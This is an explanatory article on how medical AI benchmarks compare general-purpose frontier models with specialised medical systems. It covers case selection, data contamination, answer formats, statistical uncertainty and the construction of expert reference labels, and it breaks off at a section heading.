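# Benchmarks for multimodal medical AI: comparing general-purpose frontier models with specialised systems

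## General and specialised medical models, and what a benchmark compares

A medical AI benchmark is a set of clinical cases with answers supplied by experts, and a rule for scoring a system's output against those answers. The cases may be chest X-rays, frames from a video of an operation, microscope slides or written descriptions of patients. Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, describe the usual design as a fixed input, one response and a reference answer. The definition of a benchmark in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* includes the clinical setting, the criteria for including patients, the labelling method and the metric, all of which have to be settled before anyone runs a model.

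Researchers now use these benchmarks to compare two kinds of system. General-purpose frontier models, such as those in the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, are among the strongest current models trained for all kinds of work. Specialised models are trained, or further trained, on medicine, one kind of image or a single task. Researchers have reported opposite results on which kind does better. Skobelev, Fithian and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study in Surgical AI*, found that a detector with 26 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) named the instruments in neurosurgical video more accurately than models with up to 235 billion. But in a disputed *Nature Medicine* study, described by Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, frontier models outscored two dedicated clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on text questions.

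### What goes in and what comes out

A multimodal model accepts more than one type of input. In medicine that usually means images and text, and the output is usually text. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, MedGemma, a family of medical models that Google lets anyone download. A vision encoder with 400 million parameters converts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a series of tokens, the units that a language model processes. The language model takes these tokens and the user's prompt and produces an answer one token at a time. The same model can therefore return a single word, a paragraph or the coordinates of a box, depending on the prompt.

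Many medical images do not fit this format. A CT scan is a stack of slices, and a digitised pathology slide is far larger than 896 pixels across. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from Google Research and Google DeepMind, describes giving the model at most 85 slices of a CT or MRI study, which come to 21,760 tokens. The developers sampled longer studies at equal intervals. For pathology, they cut the tissue into patches and kept up to 126, chosen at random. A benchmark may therefore test a model on only a sample of the image, which would leave out a small lesion that lies between two sampled slices.

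### Four kinds of system

Users access a general-purpose frontier model through its maker's servers and direct it with written prompts. The maker generally does not disclose the model's size. Spichak notes that many hospitals are rolling out chatbots built on such models, which vendors advertise as compliant with US health-privacy law.

A medically fine-tuned model begins as a general one. MedGemma began as Gemma 3, Google's small open model, in sizes of 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. Sellergren and colleagues first trained the vision encoder further on millions of medical images with matching text, limiting medical data to 2% of the training mixture to preserve the encoder's general abilities. They then trained the language model to work with the new encoder, using about 12% medical data. Finally, they trained the model to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher" model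 (distillation) and rewarded good outputs (reinforcement learning). A hospital can run MedGemma on its own machines and keep one version unchanged for years. The most computationally demanding model in their comparison needed about 500 times as much computation as MedGemma 4B.

Google offers MedGemma as a model for developers to build on, and warns on its *MedGemma* developer page that the model's image interpretation "isn't yet clinical-grade" and will probably need further fine-tuning. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) announced a successor on 3 December 2026. According to *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026), one version has 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for any one token, and a smaller version is designed for phones and laptops. The MedGemma results in the studies discussed here come from the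 earlier versions.

The YOLO detectors, a widely used family of small single-task models, learn from images on which people have drawn boxes around the things to find. Given a new image, a YOLO model returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence value. It can only use labels from a fixed list, and it cannot answer questions or write sentences. The surgical detector has 26 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the larger MedGemma. Clinicians have used tools this narrow for some time. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) mentions an algorithm, approved by the US Food and Drug Administration in 2019, that only detects collapsed lungs on portable chest X-rays.

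A specialised pipeline joins several components, at least one of them specialised, to do one medical task. *Intuitive Surgical SurgToolLoc and SurgVU Challenges Results* (2023) describes one team's contest entry for answering questions about videos of operations. The team ran several YOLO detectors on the video and passed the names of the detected tools to a small language model, which wrote the answer. The team didn't have to train a large model on video, but any tool the detectors missed was also missing from the language model's input. Pipelines can also combine specialised models with general-purpose frontier models. For example, Google suggests using MedGemma to process private records locally and then sending anonymised requests to a Gemini model.

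### The tasks

In classification, the system chooses from a fixed set of labels. CheXpert, for example, is a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and a system has to decide whether each of fourteen findings is present.

Localisation is the task of marking where a finding is. For VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese chest X-ray collection described by Matsuo and colleagues, radiologists drew a box around every abnormality. A common score for such boxes is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the system's box and the expert's box divided by the total area the two cover. Two boxes of equal size that overlap by half score only one third.

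In visual question answering, the system receives an image and a question about it, such as whether there is fluid around the left lung. It either picks an option or writes a free-text answer. Researchers most often report results on SLAKE and VQA-RAD, two datasets built on radiology images.

Diagnosis starts from a patient rather than a single image. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 frontier models on 29 standardised patient cases. The models did worst on the differential diagnosis, which is the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms so far. They did better on the final diagnosis. A benchmark that scores only the final diagnosis would have missed this weakness.

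Report generation means writing the findings of an imaging study as a radiologist would. The standard dataset is MIMIC-CXR, which pairs 377,110 chest X-rays with 227,835 reports from a Boston hospital. Some benchmarks also require the "impression", the radiologist's overall interpretation, which Sellergren and colleagues consider the harder part.

Items later in this list allow a wider range of acceptable answers. A finding is either present or absent, but two good radiologists will seldom describe the same X-ray in the same words.

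### Reference, training and baseline

The expert reference is the label, box, answer or report by experts against which a benchmark scores outputs. Papers also call it the gold reference or ground truth, although expert judgement can be wrong.

The systems compared on a benchmark can differ greatly in how much they have trained on its task. In zero-shot testing, a model gets an instruction and a case without prior training on examples of the task. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on such examples, after which researchers test it on cases they have held back. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) covers both settings for three open models on video of robotic surgery. The fine-tuning there used LoRA, which reduces computation by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. An ordinary YOLO detector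 has no zero-shot setting for a new set of instruments, because its labels come from its training examples. Comparing such a detector with a frontier model that has not been fine-tuned therefore usually means comparing a system trained on thousands of labelled examples with one that has had none.

A baseline is a score that other scores are compared with. The majority-class baseline is the score a system would get by always giving the most common answer. If 80 of 100 X-rays are normal, answering "normal" every time scores 80% and detects no disease. When Sellergren and colleagues fine-tuned the small Gemma 3 on a chest X-ray dataset called SIIM-ACR, it predicted the majority class, while MedGemma did not. An image-blind baseline is the score a system gets without the image. Researchers also use "baseline" more loosely to mean the unmodified model they started from.

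### Three claims in one number

The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* contains one result that favours a general-purpose model and one that favours a specialised model. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical examinations, MedGemma 1.5 answered 69.1% correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 95.1%. When the task was to write the diagnosis text for a pathology slide, MedGemma scored 49.4 and Gemini 12.2. The pathology result could be taken to support three separate claims, which need different evidence: that the specialised model scores higher, that it is clinically better at pathology, and that medical training is the reason.

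MedGemma clearly scored higher, and the test's 9,614 slides are far too many for chance to produce such a gap. But a score depends on the test set, metric and prompt, and the developers report that changing the prompt sometimes shifted results considerably.

It is harder to tell whether MedGemma is clinically better at reading slides. The metric, ROUGE-L, measures the longest sequence of words that an output shares with the expert reference, in the same order but with gaps allowed. Google had trained MedGemma on some 336,000 slides with their diagnosis texts from the same internal collection, and had used ROUGE-L as the reward in reinforcement learning, so MedGemma may have learned how these pathologists phrase a diagnosis. Some of Gemini's deficit may therefore be reference-style mismatch, meaning points lost for wording, length, format or vocabulary rather than clinical content. Multiple-choice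 pathology questions offer a rough check, because phrasing hardly matters in them. MedGemma scored 70.0% on these and Gemini 59.1%. The task is different, so the two gaps are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that MedGemma has a real advantage in pathology and that the ROUGE-L figures are a poor guide to its size.

Clinicians' judgments of the outputs would be better evidence of clinical quality, and patient outcomes would be better still, but there is hardly any evidence on outcomes. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is "insufficient evidence to claim that any of these systems" will improve patient outcomes. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research and education centre, replied in effect that this standard is too high for products like OpenEvidence, since nobody expects a reference work necessarily to change outcomes. That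 is a fair point about a lookup tool, but a weaker one about a system that reads scans. Clinical quality also depends on how a diagnosis is reached. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues point out that a correct diagnosis reached through needless or badly ordered tests is not equivalent to one reached efficiently.

Showing that specialisation causes a difference in performance requires two systems that differ in specialisation and little else. Most headline comparisons don't meet this condition, whether they favour general or specialised models. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general ones. The researchers declined to conclude that medical fine-tuning is ineffective, because the models also differed in architecture, scale of training and overall capability. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* compared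 a model with 0.1 billion parameters to a general and a medical language model, each many times larger, and the small model sorted patients' requests better than both. But only the small model had trained on the hospital's own data, as the researchers acknowledge. Since it also outperformed the medical language model, its advantage came from training on the task rather than from medical specialisation in general.

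MedGemma and Gemma 3 allow a much cleaner comparison because they have the same architecture and size. On two chest X-ray collections that Google had kept out of MedGemma's development, the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma had macro F1 scores of 48.1 and 50.1, against 32.6 and 32.0 for the same-sized Gemma 3. Macro F1 is an average over findings that penalises both misses and false alarms. These results are good evidence that medical training improved the reading of chest X-rays. The evidence is weaker for text questions, because MedGemma's training included a larger model's answers to questions from MedQA's training set, and some of the gain may come from practice with the exam.

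Specialisation can also improve a model a great deal and still leave it far below a general-purpose frontier model. On MedQA, medical training raised the small Gemma 3's score from 52.4% to 64.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93.9%.

### Who uses the answer

More than 80% of physicians already use AI tools in their practice, Spichak reports, and OpenEvidence estimates that it reaches 40% of physicians. Clinical quality matters most to a hospital or doctor choosing a tool, but privacy, price and the need to work offline can outweigh a few points on a benchmark. Sellergren and colleagues, who built MedGemma, concede that a frontier model may still be better for users who don't have these constraints and want the best broad performance.

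Regulators need evidence that a system is safe for its intended use. Gathering that evidence is manageable for an algorithm that looks for a collapsed lung but much harder for a general-purpose model, because a good score on one task covers a small part of what people will ask the model to do.

Developers have the most direct interest in the cause because they have to decide whether to pay for medical data and further training. That may depend on how much data they have. In fine-tuning experiments by Sellergren and colleagues, MedGemma's advantage over Gemma 3 as a starting point was most marked when only a tenth of the task's training examples were available.

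## Choosing the cases and the form of the questions

A medical benchmark built from a random sample of a hospital's ordinary cases shows roughly how often a system would be right in that hospital, but it includes too few cases of rare diseases to give much information about them. A designer who wants to test rare or difficult cases has to collect them deliberately, and the score then no longer estimates everyday accuracy.

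### Routine cases and teaching cases

*A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes RadM-Bench, a set of 720 radiology cases. Half are teaching cases from Eurorad, a public English-language collection. Radiologists drew the other half at random from the daily work of a large Chinese hospital. Rare diseases make up 45.6% of the teaching cases and 8.6% of the hospital cases.

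Ten models received each patient's history and images and had to list five diagnoses in order of likelihood. Two radiologists, who did not know which model had written which list, gave each diagnosis one point if it named the right class of disease, two if it also named the right organ or cause, and three if it was complete. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight that falls from 1.0 for first place to 0.2 for fifth, and kept the highest result. For example, a complete diagnosis in second place scores 2.4.

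OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.14 on the teaching cases, and InternVL3-78B, an open Chinese model, averaged 0.48. On the hospital cases they were almost level, at 0.79 and 0.75. These are old models, but the point about case selection still holds. A hospital that had used the teaching cases to decide between them would have chosen o3 for an advantage that hardly existed in its own work.

Wu and colleagues give several possible reasons. The Eurorad cases have been online for years, so o3 may have been trained on them, although the researchers did not test for this. InternVL was trained on more Chinese text, and routine cases are less tidy than textbook ones. When the researchers translated the hospital histories into English, every model's average fell, including o3's, so the Chinese text probably did not lower o3's score. This is a rough check, because machine translation loses information.

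Even the hospital half does not reflect the everyday mix of cases, because it has 40 from each of nine subspecialties, however common each is in practice. It also comes from a single hospital, and models can learn to recognise a hospital's particular scanners, habits and patients. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that identified the hospital a tissue slide came from almost perfectly from the image, and another in which models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays had relied on hospital-specific markers. If most of the sick patients come from one hospital, a model can score well by recognising that hospital. The best protection is to use cases from hospitals that contributed nothing to the training data.

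A designer also has to decide how much of each patient's scan to include. For the results above, radiologists had selected the informative slices. Wu and colleagues also gave the models the hospital's CT and MRI scans as full sequences of frames. All eight models that could process every frame scored 5% to 31% lower than they had with the selected slices. Finding the right slice is part of a radiologist's job, so a benchmark of preselected images leaves out some of the difficulty.

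### Deliberately hard cases

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 50 "spot diagnoses", which an expert should be able to make from a single image. Radiologists and trainees from several institutions contributed cases. From these, two experienced radiologists chose complex cases that had a single unambiguous diagnosis and resembled ones they had both seen in the previous five years. The final set has 24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 X-rays. An exact diagnosis earned one point, and a partly correct diagnosis earned half a point.

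Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees averaged 45%. GPT-5, the best of the five frontier models tested in August 2025, scored 30%, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 29%. The radiologists' score matters to the design because it shows that experts can solve these cases from the image alone.

Model scores have risen quickly since. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same 50 cases that November. It scored 51% through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API, which lets software call the model. The title's claim about trainees is shaky because the original paper's figures for them are inconsistent. It reports their overall accuracy as 45%, but their accuracy by type of scan as 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which averages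 56%. If 56% is right, Gemini 3.0 Pro was about level with the trainees.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, went further in selecting cases for difficulty. Their 32 cases, mostly orthopaedic, come from real patients, and each contains a feature that the clinicians expected to cause errors in a model that only matches patterns. Examples include an easily overlooked second fracture and a history that conflicts with the X-ray. The reference is what happened to the patient, including what surgeons found when they operated. Eleven cases are multiple-choice and 21 require free-text answers.

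For the free-text cases, a senior orthopaedic surgeon decided whether acting on the answer would have been acceptable care. The surgeon also rated each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy (40% of the quality score), clinical reasoning (30%), thoroughness (15%) and clinical relevance (15%). A panel of nineteen physicians reviewed the grades. The seven production systems, which included ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each passed 5 to 8 of the 32 cases (15.6% to 25%). Their free-text answers averaged 2.44 out of 5 for quality. All seven failed the same eleven cases.

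These results are poor, but they don't show how the systems compare with doctors, because no doctors took the test. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that a second system offers little protection against the first one's mistakes. But the design produced some of this agreement. Several of the wrong options were answers that systems had previously given in free text, so the same systems were likely to choose them again.

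A failure rate on cases like these is a very poor measure of everyday performance. Suppose a system misreads 5% of a hospital's X-rays. It would score zero on a benchmark made up entirely of those X-rays, although it reads the other 95% correctly. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their failure rates as everyday error rates.

Selection of this kind can also distort a comparison. If a frontier model and a specialised model each misread 5% of X-rays, independently of each other, then on a benchmark of the frontier model's failures the frontier model would score 0% and the specialised model about 95%. Hard cases are useful for identifying the kinds of mistakes systems make, and for tracking progress once ordinary cases have become too easy. For a fair comparison, the designer has to select them without looking at either system's answers.

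### Public or held-out cases

Public cases let anyone repeat a test, but developers may have trained their models on them. This is called contamination, and it is hard to prove. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, looked for it in open models. One of their methods checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a dataset's questions in their published order than in other orders. A model that trained on the published file may do this, while a model that has never seen the dataset should not.

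On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, a collection of medical image questions, all five models Xu and colleagues tested, including MedGemma, gave the published order a higher probability than other orders, while an older model without medical training did not. VQA-RAD appeared uncontaminated, and only one model showed convincing signs of contamination on SLAKE. Up to a fifth of SLAKE's images closely resembled figures in a large collection of images from medical papers, but on inspection nearly all the matches were similar views of different patients. Two other detection methods raised false alarms, flagging the non-medical model as readily as the others. The order test requires probabilities that the makers of commercial models generally don't release.

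The evidence is more direct in pathology, where many benchmarks use slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive that labels every slide with a code for the patient and the hospital. Zhang and colleagues matched these codes across datasets. They found that the training set of WSI-Bench contained 92.3% of the patients in one popular test set, 100% of those in another, and 83.1% of those in WSI-Bench's own test set. Another dataset, WSI-VQA, kept training and test patients apart, but every test patient came from a hospital that also appeared in the training data.

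Overlap between test and training data can favour either kind of system. Specialised pathology models often train directly on the Atlas, so they gain when test images come from it, whereas a frontier model trained on much of the web is more likely to have seen Eurorad. Even a small overlap can change the results. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of public brain-tumour scans, cites a study of a benchmark that used everyday photographs. In that benchmark, 3.3% of the test images duplicated training images, and removing them changed the ranking of the models.

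The data company Mercor added 200 newly written, held-out questions to MedXpertQA-MM, a public set of difficult multiple-choice questions with clinical images. Five frontier models scored 12 to 21 percentage points lower on the new questions than on the public ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell the furthest, from 83.5% to 62.7%, and dropped from first place to third. The models may have seen the public questions before, or the new ones may be harder. Harder questions alone would probably have lowered the scores more evenly, but with only 200 new questions, chance could explain part of the variation in the drops.

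The obvious remedy is to keep the cases private, though testing can still expose them. The RadLE team withholds its images and answers, and scores the outputs that other groups send in. To run its own tests, it had to upload the images to the model makers' websites. It switched off data sharing and deleted the chats, but could not rule out that the companies had kept some of the data. ClinEdge published four cases and held back 28. It also saved every conversation as a shareable link so that anyone could check the grades, but each conversation contains the case, which is hard to reconcile with keeping cases secret.

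Privacy law, an ethics committee or a data agreement often forbids researchers from sending patient images to an outside company. They can then test MedGemma or a small detector inside the hospital, but they cannot compare it with a frontier model. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by obtaining ethics approval and removing identifying details before using commercial APIs. Federated benchmarking, as in MedPerf, sends the model to the hospital instead, but this works only if the model's developer agrees to share it.

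Public data can also become unavailable. Some cases in RadBench, a set of X-ray questions from the company harrison.ai, came from a US government teaching archive that has since closed. According to the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), only 69 usable open-ended cases remain, too few for an unbiased comparison between models.

### The form of the answer

Multiple-choice questions are quick to mark and leave little room for dispute. However, they don't show whether a system would have thought of the right answer unprompted, and with five options a random guess is right 20% of the time. A system can also choose the correct option despite misreading the image. In one ClinEdge case, all seven systems picked the correct option, but the graders failed three of them for misreading the image.

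Free-text questions remove the hints that answer options give, but they let a system hedge. Sharma and colleagues posed six of their clinical scenarios in both multiple-choice and free-text form. For a patient with a degenerative neck condition, one system of seven passed the multiple-choice version and all seven passed the free-text version. According to the grading notes, a system can pass in free text by mentioning every reasonable plan, but in multiple choice it has to pick one. For a patient with several leg injuries, four systems passed the multiple-choice version and two passed the free-text version, apparently because the options pointed to an injury that systems had missed in free text.

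Across the six scenarios, 16 of 42 verdicts changed when the format changed. Sharma and colleagues treat this as proof of a format effect. But they graded only one response to each question, and they mention that the same system sometimes answered the same case differently on another day. Some of the 16 changes would probably have occurred if they had asked the same question twice.

RadLE prevents hedging by requiring a single diagnosis on one line, with no explanation or expression of doubt. This format can penalise a system for omitting findings it had identified. In one case, the patient had two abnormal joins between bones of the foot. GPT-5's reasoning identified both, but its answer named only one, probably because the prompt asked for a single diagnosis.

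The second version of the benchmark, with 200 cases and 16 models, lets a system state its confidence or answer "I don't know". A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and nearly matched the radiologists. Under the confidence scoring, Claude Fable 5 led the models with 758 points out of 2,000, well behind the radiologists' 988.7. Models trained for medicine, and open models in general, scored badly because they attempted nearly every case and were often wrong.

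A bounding box shows where a system locates a finding, but not whether the system can work out what the finding means for the patient. Many general-purpose models describe abnormalities better than they outline them, so they may score too low on a benchmark that accepts only boxes.

When a benchmark gives a full report a single score, a dozen correct sentences can hide a dangerous omission. Full reports also have the most room to differ in style from the reference answer. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* gives Claude Opus 4.7 its lowest score for findings and diagnoses, 31.9%, and suggests that the model's answers may not have followed the expected radiology format.

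### How many cases are enough

A score on 50 cases is only a rough estimate of how a system would do on many more cases of the same kind. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty. For a proportion p of n cases, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

If a model gets 15 of 50 cases right, p is 0.30, the centre is 0.314 and the half-width is 0.123, so the interval runs from about 19% to 44%. Gemini 3.0 Pro's score of 51% has an interval of about 38% to 64%, which includes both of the possible trainee averages. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many cases, so with 200 cases a score of 30% has an interval of about 24% to 37%. Adding cases doesn't correct for biased selection, because a thousand cases selected for difficulty would still only measure performance on difficult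 cases, though precisely.

Two systems may differ in quality even when their intervals overlap. When both have answered the same cases, a paired test is usually stronger because it compares them case by case, which removes the variation caused by some cases being harder than others. McNemar's test, a common choice for right-or-wrong answers, uses only the cases that exactly one system got right and measures how evenly they are split between the two systems.

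Suppose a second model gets 22 of the 50 cases right, against 15 for the first. Its interval is 31% to 58%, which overlaps heavily with the first model's. If it solved all 15 cases that the first model solved, plus seven more, the two models differ on only those seven cases, all in the second model's favour. If the two models were equally good, a split that uneven would occur only 1.6% of the time. If instead the second model solved 14 cases that the first had missed, and missed 7 that the first had solved, a split at least that uneven would occur 19% of the time. If a benchmark publishes only totals, readers can't tell these two situations apart.

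In ClinEdge, the best system passed 8 cases and the worst passed 5, and they disagreed on 11. The best system must therefore have passed 7 of those 11 and the worst the other 4, which gives a p-value of 0.55. Two equally good systems could easily differ by this much, so Sharma and colleagues are right not to rank the seven systems.

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent, but six ClinEdge scenarios appear in two formats, so the 32 cases cover only 26 distinct scenarios. The published intervals therefore somewhat understate the true uncertainty. The problem is more serious for the overall pass rate of 21.0%. Its interval, 16.2% to 26.8%, was calculated as if the 224 answers were independent, although each case has seven answers and the systems tend to fail on the same cases.

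Video makes the effect much larger, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If a benchmark has m frames from each video and the results within a video have a correlation of ρ, dividing the total number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ gives the approximate number of independent frames that would carry the same information. For example, 1,000 frames, with 50 from each of 20 operations and a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to about 39 independent frames. Treating all 1,000 as independent would give a score of 30% an interval of 27% to 33%, when the real one is closer to 18% to 46%. Researchers can avoid this error by repeatedly resampling whole patients or videos, instead of single frames, to calculate the interval.

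Images from one patient also have to be kept together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a fine-tuned model can score well by recognising a patient it has already seen, which a zero-shot frontier model can't do. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which putting pieces of the same patient's slides in both sets inflated accuracy by up to 41 percentage points. They also describe a reanalysis of a well-known lung cancer model, whose apparent performance collapsed once the researchers separated the data by patient.

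## Making the expert reference

After choosing the cases, a designer needs experts to supply the answers. Experts often disagree about medical images, so the designer also has to decide whose readings to use and what to do when they differ.

### Recruiting and instructing annotators

Researchers call the people who label the cases annotators, or readers when they interpret images. Annotators should not have built any of the systems under test. If the benchmark also measures how well doctors do, those doctors should not help make the reference. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service for the Simultaneous Assessment*, for example, compares CT software with four radiologists. Two other senior radiologists made the reference without seeing the software's output or the four readers' reports.

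Annotators also need written instructions that define each label, list the information they may use and explain what to do when they are unsure. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had two consultant radiologists label 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge without seeing the patients' histories. The labels included "lung opacity", which covers any area of increased density, and "consolidation", which means the air spaces have filled with something such as pus or fluid. Without the histories, the radiologists differed in whether they chose the broad or the specific label. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ran Score*, set a strict rule for labelling written reports. A finding counted as present only if the report mentioned it explicitly or gave unequivocal evidence of it, and as absent only if the report ruled it out or made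 it very unlikely. *Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations* (2024) offers a checklist for this kind of work.

Annotators should then label the cases independently. If they discuss the cases first, a senior colleague can sway the others, and the researchers lose the evidence of how much the annotators disagreed. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, five experienced clinicians discussed 110 images until they were unanimous. The researchers kept no individual ratings, so nobody can calculate how often the clinicians' initial diagnoses differed.

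### Measuring agreement

The percentage of cases on which two annotators agree can be misleading, because two people who both answer "normal" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two radiologists look for a finding on 100 X-rays:

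| | B: present | B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: present | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| A: absent | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The radiologists agree on 85 of the 100 X-rays, so p_o is 0.85. By chance they would both choose "present" in 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 of cases and "absent" in 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, which makes p_e 0.71. Kappa is 0.14 / 0.29, or 0.48. If the finding were more common, and they agreed it was present on 45 X-rays and absent on 40 but still disagreed on 15, kappa would be 0.70. Kappas for a rare finding and a common one are therefore hard to compare directly.

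Fytas and colleagues used weighted kappa, which counts "present" against "absent" as a worse disagreement than "present" against "uncertain". Their two radiologists reached 0.67 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) but only 0.15 for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung). When the same two labelled the patients' written reports instead of the images, kappa was between 0.80 and 0.94. The radiologist who wrote the report had already made the difficult judgement and the annotators only had to read it, so the higher agreement doesn't mean the report labels are more accurate.

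### Settling disagreements and auditing the result

Fytas and colleagues had a senior radiologist settle disagreements about the images. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists judge whether pairs of reports were clinically equivalent. When the two disagreed, a third gave an independent rating. If all three ratings differed, a fourth radiologist, who specialised in chest imaging, read their reasons and decided. *Ran Score* used voting instead of an adjudicator. Six thoracic radiologists labelled every report, and a label needed at least four votes.

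Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that an adjudicated label is only one more expert's opinion. If two radiologists disagree and a third decides, a different third radiologist might have decided the other way.

Some researchers leave out the doubtful cases. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* excludes every scan on which three senior radiologists could not reach a confident consensus. This makes the reference more reliable, but the scores then apply only to clear cases, and hospitals also have to read ambiguous scans.

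In the last step, an expert audits the finished references. These audits can find many errors. For *ClinicalBench* (2026), a set of questions about hospital records, an emergency physician rated only 44% of the audited reference answers fully correct and 29.5% wrong. A second physician might have been more lenient, but probably not enough to make the reference reliable. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports an audit of medical calculation questions whose answers GPT-4 had helped to produce. Some answers used the wrong value from the patient's notes, and others came from faulty code. Some questions had no valid answer, such as one that applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

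### Where the reference comes from

The cheapest reference is the original clinical report, from which software can extract labels for hundreds of thousands of images, though with errors. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists each checked 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. The sample had equal numbers of images from six categories, including rare ones, so these results don't give the error rate for the whole collections.

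Reports also omit findings. Of the findings that Fytas and colleagues' radiologists marked as present on the images, 59% were labelled negative from the reports. When the report itself is the reference for a written answer, its house style can also affect how models rank. Jeong and colleagues changed the ranking by rewriting the same findings in another style.

Fresh labels, made from the images by new annotators, show what a reader can see without other information, but they miss what the original radiologist inferred from the patient's history. In the Cambridge data, 40% of the findings recorded as present in the reports were negative in the image labels. The choice of labels also affected which model ranked first for individual findings. For atelectasis, the best model under the report labels fell to ninth under the image labels. For consolidation, the best model under the image labels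 ranked thirteenth under the report labels. Averaged over four findings, however, the same model ranked first under both. Fytas and colleagues don't consider either source better in general. Image labels suit a test of what a system can see, and report labels suit a test of whether it reaches the interpretation that guided the patient's care.

A panel consensus reduces the effect of one reader's slips, but it is expensive and can't remove errors that the whole panel shares, for instance because its members trained in the same department.

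Pathology and follow-up come closest to an independent answer, but they aren't available for every patient, and doctors mainly biopsy patients who already look suspicious. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* therefore uses pathology for biopsied lesions and the judgement of two senior physicians for the rest, so the strength of the reference varies with how worrying the lesion looked. Pathologists also disagree with each other. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, cite a study of 60 melanoma cases in three Spanish hospitals in which kappa was only about 0.5.

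With follow-up, researchers wait to see which patients turn out to have the disease, and the length of the wait can bias a comparison between clinicians and AI. In breast screening, radiologists' suspicions lead to biopsies, so the cancers they notice are recorded sooner than the ones they miss. A short follow-up therefore makes radiologists look more accurate than they are, while a long one counts cancers that nobody could have seen on the original image. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* compares periods of 12, 24, 36 and 48 months to find one that is fair to both radiologists and AI.

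In a newer approach, a language model drafts the reference and experts approve it. *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for a benchmark of 5,620 online consultations from a Chinese internet hospital. A model drafted a list of criteria for each case, with positive points for good advice and negative points for unsafe or unsupported claims. Physicians sent back corrections until they had no more to make.

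Approving a draft is easier than writing a reference from scratch, but an expert who sees a plausible answer may accept it without thinking of a better one. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) report that radiologists confirmed more than 90% of the decisions they reviewed from an automatic report-scoring method. The researchers say this shows that the decisions survived expert review, not that they matched an unaided reading. If a model writes the draft, the reference may also favour related models.

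### A detailed case: MetricEval-BodyCT

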